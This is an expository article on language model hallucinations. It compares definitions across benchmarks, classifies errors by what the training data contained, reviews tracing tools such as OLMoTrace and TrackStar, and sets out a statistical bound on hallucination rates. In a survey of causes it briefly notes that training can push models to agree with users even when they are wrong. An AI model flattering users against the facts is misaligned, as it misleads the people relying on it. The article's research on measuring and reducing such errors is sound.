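# Where language model hallucinations come from, and how their rates differ between domains

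## What counts as a hallucination

In research on language models, a hallucination is a statement by a model that is false, or that has no support in anything the model received or learned from. Typical examples are a citation of a scientific paper that does not exist and a line of code that loads a nonexistent software package. The word comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). In computer vision, it first referred to the useful invention of missing detail in an image. Machine translation researchers then used it for translations that were disconnected from the source sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history to the present, when the word covers almost any fluent falsehood.

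This widening has left the field without an agreed definition. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen bibliographic databases in 2024 and found no consistent usage. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

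The disagreement matters because every measured rate depends on how hallucination is defined. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) found hallucination scores for GPT-4 between 4% and 86%, depending on the task. Part of that range may come from differences in how errors are defined for each task.

### Where an answer comes from

During pretraining, a language model processes an enormous body of writing, the training data, and learns to estimate which word or word fragment comes next. This rewards likely text, including falsehoods that many people have written down. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two further stages. Developers first train the model on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text. They then adjust it towards the responses that people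 prefer.

A trained model can draw on two sources for an answer, its parametric knowledge and its context. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights, the numbers fixed in training, without looking anything up. Context is the text supplied with the question, such as a report to summarise. Retrieval means fetching documents, by web search or from a collection, and adding them to the context so that the answer can draw on both sources. The model can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

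A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. *FActScore* (2023) judged units smaller than a sentence, which it called atomic facts. "Atomic claims" is a more neutral term, since many of them turn out to be false. An atomic claim is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check separately. For instance, one sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress yields the claims that the flag carries a chrysanthemum, that its background is white and that it is square. A verifier, which may be a program, a database or another model, then checks whether each claim has support.

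*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims weigh the same, and the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are tolerable for short biographies but much less so for medicine, where guidelines conflict and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date. The choice of unit also limits what a test can detect. Ravichander and colleagues use the cited paper's title as the unit when they check scientific references, so a real paper passes even if it does not support the claim it is cited for.

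### Faithfulness and factuality

The older definitions came from tasks with a source text, where researchers call an output faithful if the source supports everything in it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had trained annotators check one-sentence summaries, written by journalists and by four automatic systems, of 500 BBC articles. The annotators counted any words the article didn't support as a hallucination, even if they were true.

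Maynez and colleagues sorted hallucinated stretches of summaries by where their material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. One summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", but the article mentions Khan and the office without confirming that he held it. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that isn't in the article. Another summary placed the mayoral election in 2016, a year the article never mentions. The year was correct, and the journalist's own summary had added it too.

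That example shows why factuality, meaning truth about the world, should be judged separately from faithfulness. By the faithfulness standard, between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of those by journalists, who routinely put background into an opening line. If only false statements counted, most of the journalists' additions would presumably no longer be hallucinations, but over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations still would be.

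*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. If a source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary says 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source doesn't mention, the addition is extrinsic. The two sets of definitions mostly agree, but under the 2020 one the wrong Ebola date is arguably extrinsic, because "2021" does not appear in the source.

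This scheme is hard to apply to chatbots, since most questions to them come without a document. Huang and colleagues responded with two broad classes. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the context, or the model's own reasoning. The second class is wide enough to include a model that is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and instead answers, correctly, that the capital is Paris. Liu and colleagues would count this as a failure to follow instructions rather than a hallucination.

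A third survey, *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), separates conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier output, and with established facts. To keep the rule clear, Zhang and colleagues treat everything unverifiable as a conflict with fact, but they concede that this includes harmless output such as a proposed idea for a research paper. They exclude answers that are merely vague or incomplete.

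### Four definitions in current use

The benchmarks that supply most of the numbers in this field use narrower definitions, and they are not interchangeable.

**False about the world.** In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ask models 6,000 questions without giving them documents or tools, and compare the answers with authoritative sources. When asked for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, a model is correct if it answers 24.8, partially correct if it answers 25, and incorrect if it answers 28.0. If it admits that it doesn't know, the response is marked "not attempted". They explicitly set aside conflicts with the prompt or the training data, so the grade doesn't depend on what the model had the chance to learn.

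Ravichander and colleagues define a hallucination as a fact "not aligned with established world knowledge or with provided context". When a task supplies a source text, any claim the text does not support counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. Every other task has one designated source of truth, such as the Python Package Index for software packages. The researchers acknowledge that choosing a different source could change which claims count as hallucinations. Models should decline to answer some of the prompts. One asks about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, whose lives did not overlap, and a model that answers as if they had met has hallucinated.

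**Inconsistent with the context or the training data.** *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality entirely. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to, either in training or in the prompt. An answer can therefore be false without being a hallucination, if the training data supported it. A true answer can also be a hallucination. For example, if a model is given a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and is asked where they were held according to the document, the answer "Paris" is factually correct but a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

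Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for content inconsistent with the training data, whereas Maynez and colleagues used it for material from outside the source document. In the newer scheme, "intrinsic" covers content that contradicts the supplied context or lacks support in it. The correct year 2016 in the election summary was therefore extrinsic under the 2020 definition but is intrinsic under the 2025 one, because the article does not support it and the training data presumably do. Anyone comparing "extrinsic hallucination rates" across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

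This definition is appealing because it holds a model only to what it could have learned. It is harder to apply, since a tester would need to know what was in the training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a proxy, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and generate their questions from its pages. They also ask about invented animals, medicines and shops, on which no training data can exist. The Wikipedia questions are close to an ordinary test of factual accuracy, and the team found that SimpleQA, a factuality benchmark that takes about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia, ranks models similarly. If a model repeats a myth from elsewhere on the web that Wikipedia corrects, the test will count the answer as a hallucination, even though it isn't one under the definition.

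**False in a specified world.** Liu and colleagues try to fit all of these into one template. An evaluator first specifies a reference world *W*, such as a document, a database or the state of a game. The evaluator then specifies the view *V*, which is the part of *W* the model can see, and a conflict policy *P*, which is the rule for which source prevails when sources disagree. Together these determine a truth function *T*, which labels each atomic claim *c* in the response to an input *x* as true, false or unknown. The response contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim.

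Suppose the prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. That reply is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world, but correct if the real world is. The template leaves open which world to use but requires the choice to be explicit. Liu and colleagues accept that for open questions the reference can only be something bounded and dated, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia.

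*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition in settings where the reference world is fully known: small grid-based games, chess positions and recorded sessions at a computer terminal. In the games and chess, software computes the right answer from the state of the world, so nobody has to judge what is true.

These definitions differ on two points. The first is whether claims that nobody can verify count as hallucinations. They do for Huang and colleagues and for Zhang and colleagues, but the specified-world scheme classes them as "unknown". The second is whether hedged errors count. Kim and colleagues argue that only a confident error is a hallucination, because a hedge such as "I am not sure, but maybe" warns the reader. Of the 24 authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having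 done so in their own work. A benchmark's hallucination rate also depends on how it treats abstention and hedging.

### Four hard cases

The definitions agree on an invented court case. They come apart on errors of a more ordinary kind.

| Case | False about the world | Unsupported by context or established knowledge | Inconsistent with context or training data | False in a specified world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
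| A true sentence in a summary whose source lacks it | No | Yes | Yes | No, unless the rules make whatever the source omits false |
| A common myth repeated from the training data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the reference is the real world |
| A fact that was true at training time and is now out of date | Yes | Yes, if the reference is current | No | Depends on the date of the reference |
| An arithmetic slip | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

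The 2016 case, discussed above, is an example of a summary that adds a true fact missing from its source. The addition is harmless if the reader wants information about the election, but it is a defect if the reader wants to know what the article contains, as a lawyer would when summarising a witness statement. The specified-world entry shows a gap in the claim to unify earlier definitions. If a source does not mention a point, the truth of a statement about that point is unknown, and the statement cannot be counted as false. The older notion of an extrinsic hallucination therefore fits only if the evaluator adds a rule that the source is complete.

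Huang and colleagues' example of a myth is the belief that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, when he improved on existing designs. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a benchmark built around such errors, called "imitative falsehoods", and many later papers cite it as a hallucination test. Bang and colleagues object that a model which repeats its training data has reproduced its source accurately, and that the fault lies in the data. The objection is reasonable for a developer deciding what to repair, but the user still receives a false statement.

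The definitions disagree in the same way about outdated facts. A model whose training data end in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. Bang and colleagues call this a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, because the answer matches everything the model could have learned. Jackson and colleagues would mark it wrong. They accept that this puts older models at a disadvantage because they think it fair to reward recent knowledge. The effect on their scores is small, since fewer than 2% of their questions depend on information first published in 2025. Under the specified-world scheme, the answer is true against a 2023 snapshot and false against a current one.

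It is debatable whether arithmetic errors are hallucinations at all. Huang and colleagues describe a model that reduces 2*x* + 3 = 11 to 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3. They classify this as a faithfulness hallucination because the conclusion contradicts the preceding step. Ravichander and colleagues likewise count a wrong answer to whether 7411 is prime. Under the training-data definition, it is unclear whether such errors count. The answer *x* = 3 conflicts with the equation in the prompt, but the paper does not discuss whether a miscalculation is inconsistent with the context in the intended sense, and the training data may contain neither the right result nor the wrong one.

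Counting miscalculations as hallucinations can change what a score measures. In the grid games of *HalluWorld*, GPT-5.5 erred on 0.4% of questions about things directly in view and on 25.3% of questions that required working out the result of an action. All of these errors count as hallucinations, but many of them look more like miscalculations than invented facts.

### Conflict and cause

Every label so far describes a mismatch between an output and some reference, without identifying its cause. Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic errors come from a poor grasp of the document and extrinsic ones from a system that drifts into free text generation, but their annotators recorded only the mismatch. Even a conflict with the training data doesn't identify the cause, since Bang and colleagues trace hallucinations to missing knowledge, contradictory or noisy data, and faults in the model.

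In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The training data may have ended before the announcement, included a page that wrongly reported Murakami's victory, or contained the correct result many times, with the model producing the more familiar name anyway. The answer is labeled a hallucination in all three cases. Ravichander and colleagues classify such errors as Type A if the training data held the correct fact, Type B if it held the false one, and Type C if it held neither. Assigning a type requires searching the training data, because the wrong answer is the same in each case.

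## Sorting hallucinations by what the training data contained

Surveys usually list possible causes of hallucinations. Huang and colleagues group them by stage. The data may contain falsehoods, biases and poor fine-tuning examples, and may lack facts that are rare, recent or under copyright. Training can push a model to give answers that go beyond its knowledge, or to agree with users even when they are wrong. At inference, when the finished model writes its answer, random choice among likely words can produce a wrong one. Bang and colleagues attribute hallucinations to unseen or limited knowledge, contradictory or noisy data, and modelling error. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, sorts seventeen factors under data, model and prompt, and includes deliberate attacks on the model among the prompt-related ones. *Large Language Models Hallucination*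 (2025) also groups causes by stage of development.

A developer can use such a list to decide where to look, but not to determine which cause produced a given error. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model links phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disease, to a mutation in the haemoglobin gene, when the disease is caused by mutations in the PAH gene. They attribute the error to the rarity of specialised medical text in the training data. That is plausible, but a mistaken web page or an unlucky choice of word could have produced the same sentence, and they report no search that would distinguish these causes. For the myth that Edison invented the light bulb, they assume that the training data repeat it often. The headings also overlap. Fine-tuning on facts new to the model appears under both data and training in their list, and under model-related causes in Bang and colleagues'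 list.

### Types A, B and C

In a paper presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Ravichander and colleagues tried to trace individual errors to their origins. They took claims that their verifiers had marked as hallucinated, drawn from about 150,000 responses by 14 models, and searched for them in large text collections with a tool called WIMBD. An error is Type A if the pretraining data contained the correct fact, Type B if it contained the false claim, and Type C if it contained neither. Type B also covers statements that appear in the data in a specific context and lose their original meaning outside it.

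An error can be both Type A and Type B. For example, a large web collection could include accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that say he was born in Kenya. In tasks with a supplied text, errors can also have a fourth origin, which is inferences that the text doesn't support. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, Type B errors would not count as hallucinations.

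The types would be useful because they suggest different remedies. Ravichander and colleagues expect retrieval to help with rare facts if the documents contain the answer. If they don't, having models express uncertainty may work better. A developer with many Type B errors might instead clean the data.

### Software packages

The most detailed numbers are for software packages, the ready-made code that a Python program imports. The team gave the models 1,085 programming problems from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and extracted every import from the models' code. A program looked up each name in the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public catalogue of Python packages, and then in the documentation of the modules that come with Python. A name missing from both counted as hallucinated. For eight models, the team then searched a text collection for the hallucinated names.

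| Model | Collection searched | Distinct hallucinated names | Found in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 73 | 28 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 53 | 23 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 58 | 26 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 61 | 31 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 38 | 16 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 25 | 13 (52%) |

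Of these models, only OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has public training data, a collection called Dolma. For Meta's Llama models the team searched C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and for OpenAI's GPT models it searched OpenWebText, an open imitation of an early OpenAI dataset.

The team read matching documents for five names per model to see how the names had got into the training data. Some names belonged to files inside a programmer's own project, which nobody else can import. Others were packages that PyPI lists under a different name, packages since deprecated, or classes and functions within another package. Some came from programs in languages other than Python. The typical source was ordinary code that a model reused in the wrong place, which is the second half of the Type B definition.

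For example, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B both produced the name `rest_framework`. Suppose a model imports it while building a web service. The checker finds no `rest_framework` in PyPI or among Python's own modules, so it counts the name as a hallucination. If a search of C4 then turns up a tutorial with the same line of code, the error is Type B.

The tutorial in the training data and the model's answer are both correct. Programmers install this package, the Django REST framework, as `djangorestframework` but import it as `rest_framework`, and the line runs on any computer that has the package. Similarly, `win32com` and `pythoncom`, also on the team's list, come with a package called `pywin32`. A user could still run into trouble by trying to install a package under its import name.

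The list also includes `your_module`, `yourapp` and `my_class`, which look like placeholders for the reader to replace. Such names appear in any large collection of code, and writing one isn't really a claim that the package exists. The percentages in the table therefore mix real errors, harmless conventions and faults in the check, and the paper doesn't give the proportions.

The percentages also count each distinct name once, however often the model produced it. Llama-3-70B produced 100 hallucinated imports but only 29 different names. If a few names account for most of the 100, the share of its errors with a match in C4 could be well above or below 72%.

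### Senators and impossible meetings

The senator prompts asked whether there had ever been a US senator who represented a certain state and had attended a certain college. The right answer was always no, and a model that answered yes had to name someone. Ravichander and colleagues analysed 500 instances for OLMo, three sizes of Llama-2 and two of Llama-3, and looked up each senator's real education in Wikidata, a public database. For the Llama models, C4 often contained the correct college, so these were Type A errors.

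One of these prompts asked for a senator from Kentucky who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. Mistral's Mixtral model named John Breckinridge, who had studied at the College of William & Mary. The team didn't trace Mixtral's errors, but this answer can illustrate the rules. If the collection contains a Wikipedia article that says where Breckinridge studied, the error is Type A. The next step is to read a sample of ten documents that mention both Breckinridge and the University of Pennsylvania. If the sample supports the claim that he studied there, the error is also Type B. If no document mentions him with either institution, the error is Type C.

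In practice, hallucinations are harder to sort this way. Kentucky sent two men called John Breckinridge to the Senate, a grandfather and his grandson, so someone has to decide which one the model's answer refers to. The grandson studied law at Transylvania University, and the name's resemblance to "Pennsylvania" may have contributed to the mistake. Searching the training data for the correct or the false fact would not show whether it did.

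The rules also don't cover every error. If Breckinridge and the University of Pennsylvania appear together on a page that doesn't say he studied there, and the collection has no Wikipedia article on his education, the error belongs to none of the three types.

The meaning of "the correct fact" is also unclear here. The correct answer to the question was no, but probably no document states that Kentucky never had a senator from that university. Establishing it would mean checking every senator the state has had, whereas the search finds only the education of the one person the model named. Type A then means that the training data contained a fact that rules out the model's answer, which is a weaker claim than that the data contained the right answer.

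The results were different for prompts that, like the one about Nietzsche and Watt, asked about a meeting that could not have happened. In response to one, Falcon-40B wrote that the comedian Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani, a missionary nun who died in 1930, became friends in the early 1960s while writing for a television show. The team sampled 100 cases from each of three models that had confirmed at least 100 such meetings: OLMo, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B.

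An error counted as Type B if a single document contained both names. This test is generous, since a list of famous people would pass it. Even so, the two names rarely appeared together in a training document for any of the three models. I think this is the paper's best evidence that models can produce a detailed falsehood without a source to copy.

 The OLMo result carries the most weight, because a search of public training data can show that something is absent.

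The team classifies such an error as Type A rather than Type C if the training data give both people's birth and death dates alongside their names. A model could then have worked out that the meeting was impossible, but only by comparing the dates.

### Summaries and simplified texts

When a prompt supplies the text, a model can hallucinate by misreading it or by adding to it. Ravichander and colleagues examined summaries by models that scored at least 0.85 on utility, a measure that rewards supported claims and gives refusals zero. They checked 100 hallucinated statements by hand and discarded unclear cases. In 83, the model had misread the source, usually by getting a person, thing or action wrong. In the other 17, it had added an outside fact.

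This result applies to models that summarise well. OLMo, a relatively weak model, accounted for 11 of the 17 additions, and 46% of a separate sample of 50 of its errors were additions. In one extreme case, Llama-3-8B was given an article about Bob Barker's return to the game show *The Price Is Right* and summarised the reviews of the series *Daredevil* instead.

The team looked in the pretraining data for the source of OLMo's additions. Of these additions, 87% contained a checkable fact, and 30% added a date or other time detail. For each checkable fact, the team read ten relevant documents and found no evidence of it. This is consistent with Type C, although ten documents are a small part of a collection of billions.

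In the simplification study, models rewrote a passage in plainer language. Of 100 hallucinated statements, 49 inserted new information, 49 substituted something for what the passage said, and 7 created an unsupported claim by deleting something. Some did more than one of these. Over 90% of the insertions and substitutions were severe, meaning they introduced a new idea or substantially changed the main one.

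In 49 cases there was a hallucinated term to search for, and 65.3% of these terms occurred in the pretraining data. This is weak evidence about where the hallucinations came from, because a term can easily occur in a web-scale collection without anyone having made the false claim in which the model used it.

### What the searches can establish

The three studies of open questions share the labels A, B and C, but they apply different tests.

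| Study | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | No test | The name appears in the collection | No separate test |
| Senators | A Wikipedia article gives the correct college | The wrong college appears with the senator's name, and a sample of ten documents supports the false claim | The name appears with neither college |
| Meetings | Both people's birth and death dates appear in documents with their names | One document contains both names | The dates of at least one person never appear with the name |

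A senator error counts as Type B only if a document supports the falsehood, whereas a package error needs only a matching string. Part of the difference in results comes from these tests, so the results don't show that code has more Type B errors than history does. The meeting rules also allow an error to be both Type B and Type C, which the definitions exclude, if two names share a page but one person's dates are missing.

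The package study has no test for Type A, and one would be hard to design, because when a model imports a package that doesn't exist, there may be several real ones it should have used. The names that the search failed to find are not necessarily Type C either, particularly for models whose training data are secret.

C4 is a poor substitute for a Llama model's training data. Some evidence comes from RedPajama, a family of open models whose makers followed the original LLaMA recipe using public data. Its training collection includes C4, Wikipedia, scientific papers, code from GitHub, Stack Exchange and several years of web pages. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) lists how often sample phrases occur in each part. C4 accounts for less than 8% of the occurrences of "Manifesto". A search of C4 alone could miss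 most mentions of a package, especially those in code.

For the Llama models, a match in C4 is reasonable evidence that the name was in the training data, but a missing match is poor evidence that it wasn't, so the true shares could be well above those in the table. For the GPT models, even a match is uncertain evidence. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that undisclosed data limit the accuracy of their attributions, and they call for more open models. Marone, a researcher who has used OLMo to study outdated knowledge, told Ai2 that open models made it possible to say with confidence what was in the training data, but that analysing collections of this size is still very hard.

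The samples are also small. If the 25 names from GPT-4 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around its 52% would run from about 33% to 70%. That range includes the figures for six of the other seven models. The share rises with model size in both Llama families, which is suggestive, but different results for a few names could reverse the order.

A larger problem, in practice, is the lack of a comparison group. The finding that 38% to 72% of hallucinated names occur in a collection doesn't show that their presence made the models produce them. Testing that would require checking how often equally plausible names that no model produced occur there. If around half of those names did too, the matches would explain very little.

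Ravichander and colleagues describe the types as likely origins rather than proven causes, and leave to future work the question of what a model would have said if particular documents had been missing from its training. They also concede that they searched for facts as the models stated them, which could miss facts the data contains only implicitly. A biography might say that a senator "returned to Williamsburg to finish his degree" without naming the college. A search for the college would miss it, so a Type A error could be misclassified as Type C.

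Facts in the training data also differ in how often they appear, but Type A groups those that appear once with those that appear ten thousand times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Tracing answers in fully open models

Researchers don't need substitute collections for models whose training data is open. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares an answer from an OLMo model with everything the model saw in pretraining and the later stages of training, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or word fragments).

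The tool finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the data and is not part of a longer match. It does this quickly by using an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, which lets the tool look up a phrase much like a word in a dictionary. It then keeps the stretches that are long and contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation. For answers averaging about 458 tokens, this took 4.5 seconds.

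A 13-billion-parameter OLMo model claimed that its knowledge ended in August 2023, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) reports that the tool found the false date in examples from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The developers then removed statements about knowledge cutoffs from the post-training data of the next model, a 32-billion-parameter version.

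This looks like a clear Type B error, but Ravichander and colleagues mention only pretraining data in their definitions. If the false date was missing from that data, the error would not count as Type B under their scheme. The scheme should now include post-training data too, since companies use it to teach a model how to describe itself. The case also comes close to a causal test, because the developers changed the data. A full test would require training the same model with and without those examples and comparing the answers.

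Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer, or even as support for it. The documents' relevance is also limited. In an early version of the tool, a human expert gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the top five an average of 1.43. Later tuning modestly raised the scores that an AI judge gave to the results.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method beyond 15 tokens, because each new name split the match into short pieces that many documents share. Exact search suits package names because they are short and fixed, but a false claim about a person can be worded in many ways, and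 a search for one wording will miss the others.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested whether the frequency of word sequences in the training data predicts hallucination. They searched nearly all of the 1.3-trillion-token collection used to train the two RedPajama models, counting how often short word sequences from each question and answer occurred. They classed an answer as hallucinated if it did not match a reference answer.

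For general-knowledge questions, counts of the question's wording in the training data scored about 0.6 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability the model assigned to its answer was a better predictor. Adding the counts to that probability raised the best classifier's accuracy from 64% to 73% on one set of questions, but only from 77.6% to 78.1% on another. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model was producing stock phrases. The presence of an answer's words in the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is true, although word counts are only a rough measure of whether the data contain the fact itself.

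### Presence and influence

A different family of methods tries to identify which training documents affected an answer. The direct way would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the answers, but that takes far too much compute for large models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximation called TrackStar.

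For any piece of text, one can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which each of the model's weights would have to change to make that text more or less likely. TrackStar corrects and compresses the gradients and scales them to the same length. The influence of a training passage *m* on an answer *q* is then the product of the two:

*I*(*m*, *q*) = *G*(*m*) · *G*(*q*)

A value near 1 means training on the passage would push the weights in the direction that favours the answer, while a value near 0 means the passage is irrelevant to the answer.

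The team tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model with 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each fact, TrackStar and BM25, a standard keyword search, each picked ten sentences out of 19.6 million from Wikipedia. To measure a chosen sentence's real influence, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

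The keyword search was better at finding sentences that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding sentences that change the model's answer. Many of the influential passages reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common or what kind of answer fits a question, without containing the fact. For example, a page about another American college might make "USA" a more likely answer for Carleton.

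The searches by Ravichander and colleagues look for documents that state a fact, but these are often not the documents that most influence the model's answers, so Types A and B have no simple interpretation. A false statement in the data may have contributed little to a Type B error. A Type C error may be traceable to many documents that each made the wrong answer slightly more likely. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a related proposal from 2025, which traces hallucinations to associations between fragments of text that outweigh the correct ones.

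This finding may not hold for larger models or for hallucinations. Chang and colleagues found that the gap between training text that states a fact and text that influences the answer narrows as models grow and train on more text, and their largest model is small by current standards. They also traced correct answers. Wrong answers probably behave similarly, but confirming that would require running the same test on hallucinations.

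### Sorting errors without the training data

Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't apply these methods to their models. Two recent proposals sort errors by the model's behaviour instead.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* proposes classifying errors by rephrasing the question. If the model answers correctly under some equivalent wording, the original error is a semantic illusion. If the error recurs under every wording, it is a confabulation. A correct answer to a rephrased question shows that the model can access the knowledge without being changed or given more information. If the model could neither deduce nor guess the fact, this implies that the training data contained it, which is what Type A requires.

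If an error persists through every rephrasing tried, its cause remains unclear. The model may have copied a myth from its training data, never seen the fact, or seen it too rarely to learn it. It may also know the fact but need a wording that nobody tried.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) asks the same question repeatedly and compares the answers. Transient hallucinations vary between attempts, which the paper attributes to missing knowledge. Stubborn ones repeat the same wrong fact with high confidence. Equating transient errors with Type C and stubborn ones with Type B would be premature, as the Breckinridge example shows. A model might name him every time because a web page made the false claim, or because his is the most familiar name among Kentucky's early senators. The answers would be equally stable in both cases, and only a search of the training data could show whether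 such a page existed.

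## How gaps and falsehoods in training data produce false statements

Language models make more mistakes about facts that their training data rarely mention. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The more such documents there were, the more accurately models answered, and the study found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

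This helps explain why a model may not know a fact, but not why it states a falsehood instead of admitting ignorance. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proposed a purely statistical explanation in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They argued that a model that predicts text well will produce certain kinds of falsehood even if everything in its training data is true. They generalised the argument with two co-authors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

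### The argument for rare facts

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help with a stranger's. By contrast, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having seen that comparison, so there is no statistical reason for it to err.

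Falsehoods must also greatly outnumber truths. For example, each person has one birthday and 364 plausible wrong ones, ignoring leap days. The remaining assumptions about the data, that every training statement is true and that the world doesn't change, make errors less likely. Real data contain falsehoods and go out of date, so real error rates should be higher.

The last premise is that the model is calibrated. Weather forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they give a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to statements match, on average, how often such statements occur in real text. If the training data never mention someone's birthday, a model can be calibrated without knowing it by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 dates, but almost any date it then produces will be wrong.

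The size of the problem depends on how much is missing from the data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the items that appear exactly once in a sample. If 20% of the birthday statements in a collection are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of the next statements collected should concern people who are new to the collection. The share of statements that appear only once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates the share of facts that are missing. A calibrated model has to produce statements about those missing facts roughly as often as real text does.

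### From recognising to generating

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives the bound by comparing generating true statements with recognising them. In the recognition test, half the statements are true ones drawn from the source of the training data and half are random errors. Any language model can be used to classify them. If there are *E* possible errors, a statement is classified as true when the model assigns it a probability above 1/*E*, and as an error otherwise.

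If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/*E*. The statement makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, so its share of the model's output is at least twice its share of the test.

Now suppose the model rejects some true statements because it gives them low probabilities. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. If there are *V* true statements in all, those below the threshold can account for at most *V*/*E* of its output, which is very little when errors greatly outnumber truths. The rest of its low-probability output must be false. Adding the two cases gives

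generation error ≥ 2 × test error − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

For a birthday that the training data never mention, the model can do no better than chance on the test. Because these birthdays were absent from training, the proof can treat them as if they were drawn at random afterward. The expected test error on them is therefore one half, and doubling it gives the full share of missing facts.

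The resulting theorem covers questions and allows "I don't know" as an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are wrong, *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples.

If 20 million of 100 million training examples about birthdays each give the only mention of a person's birthday, the singleton rate is 0.20. Subtracting the second term (2/364, or about 0.005) and the third (about 0.015) shows that a perfectly calibrated model would give a wrong date in at least 18.0% of its responses. With only one million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to 7.7%.

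The 20% is a share of mentions, not people. If the other 80 million examples covered 10 million people eight times each, two-thirds of the people would be singletons. The theorem also assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the training data, so a test made up of questions about obscure people would produce more errors.

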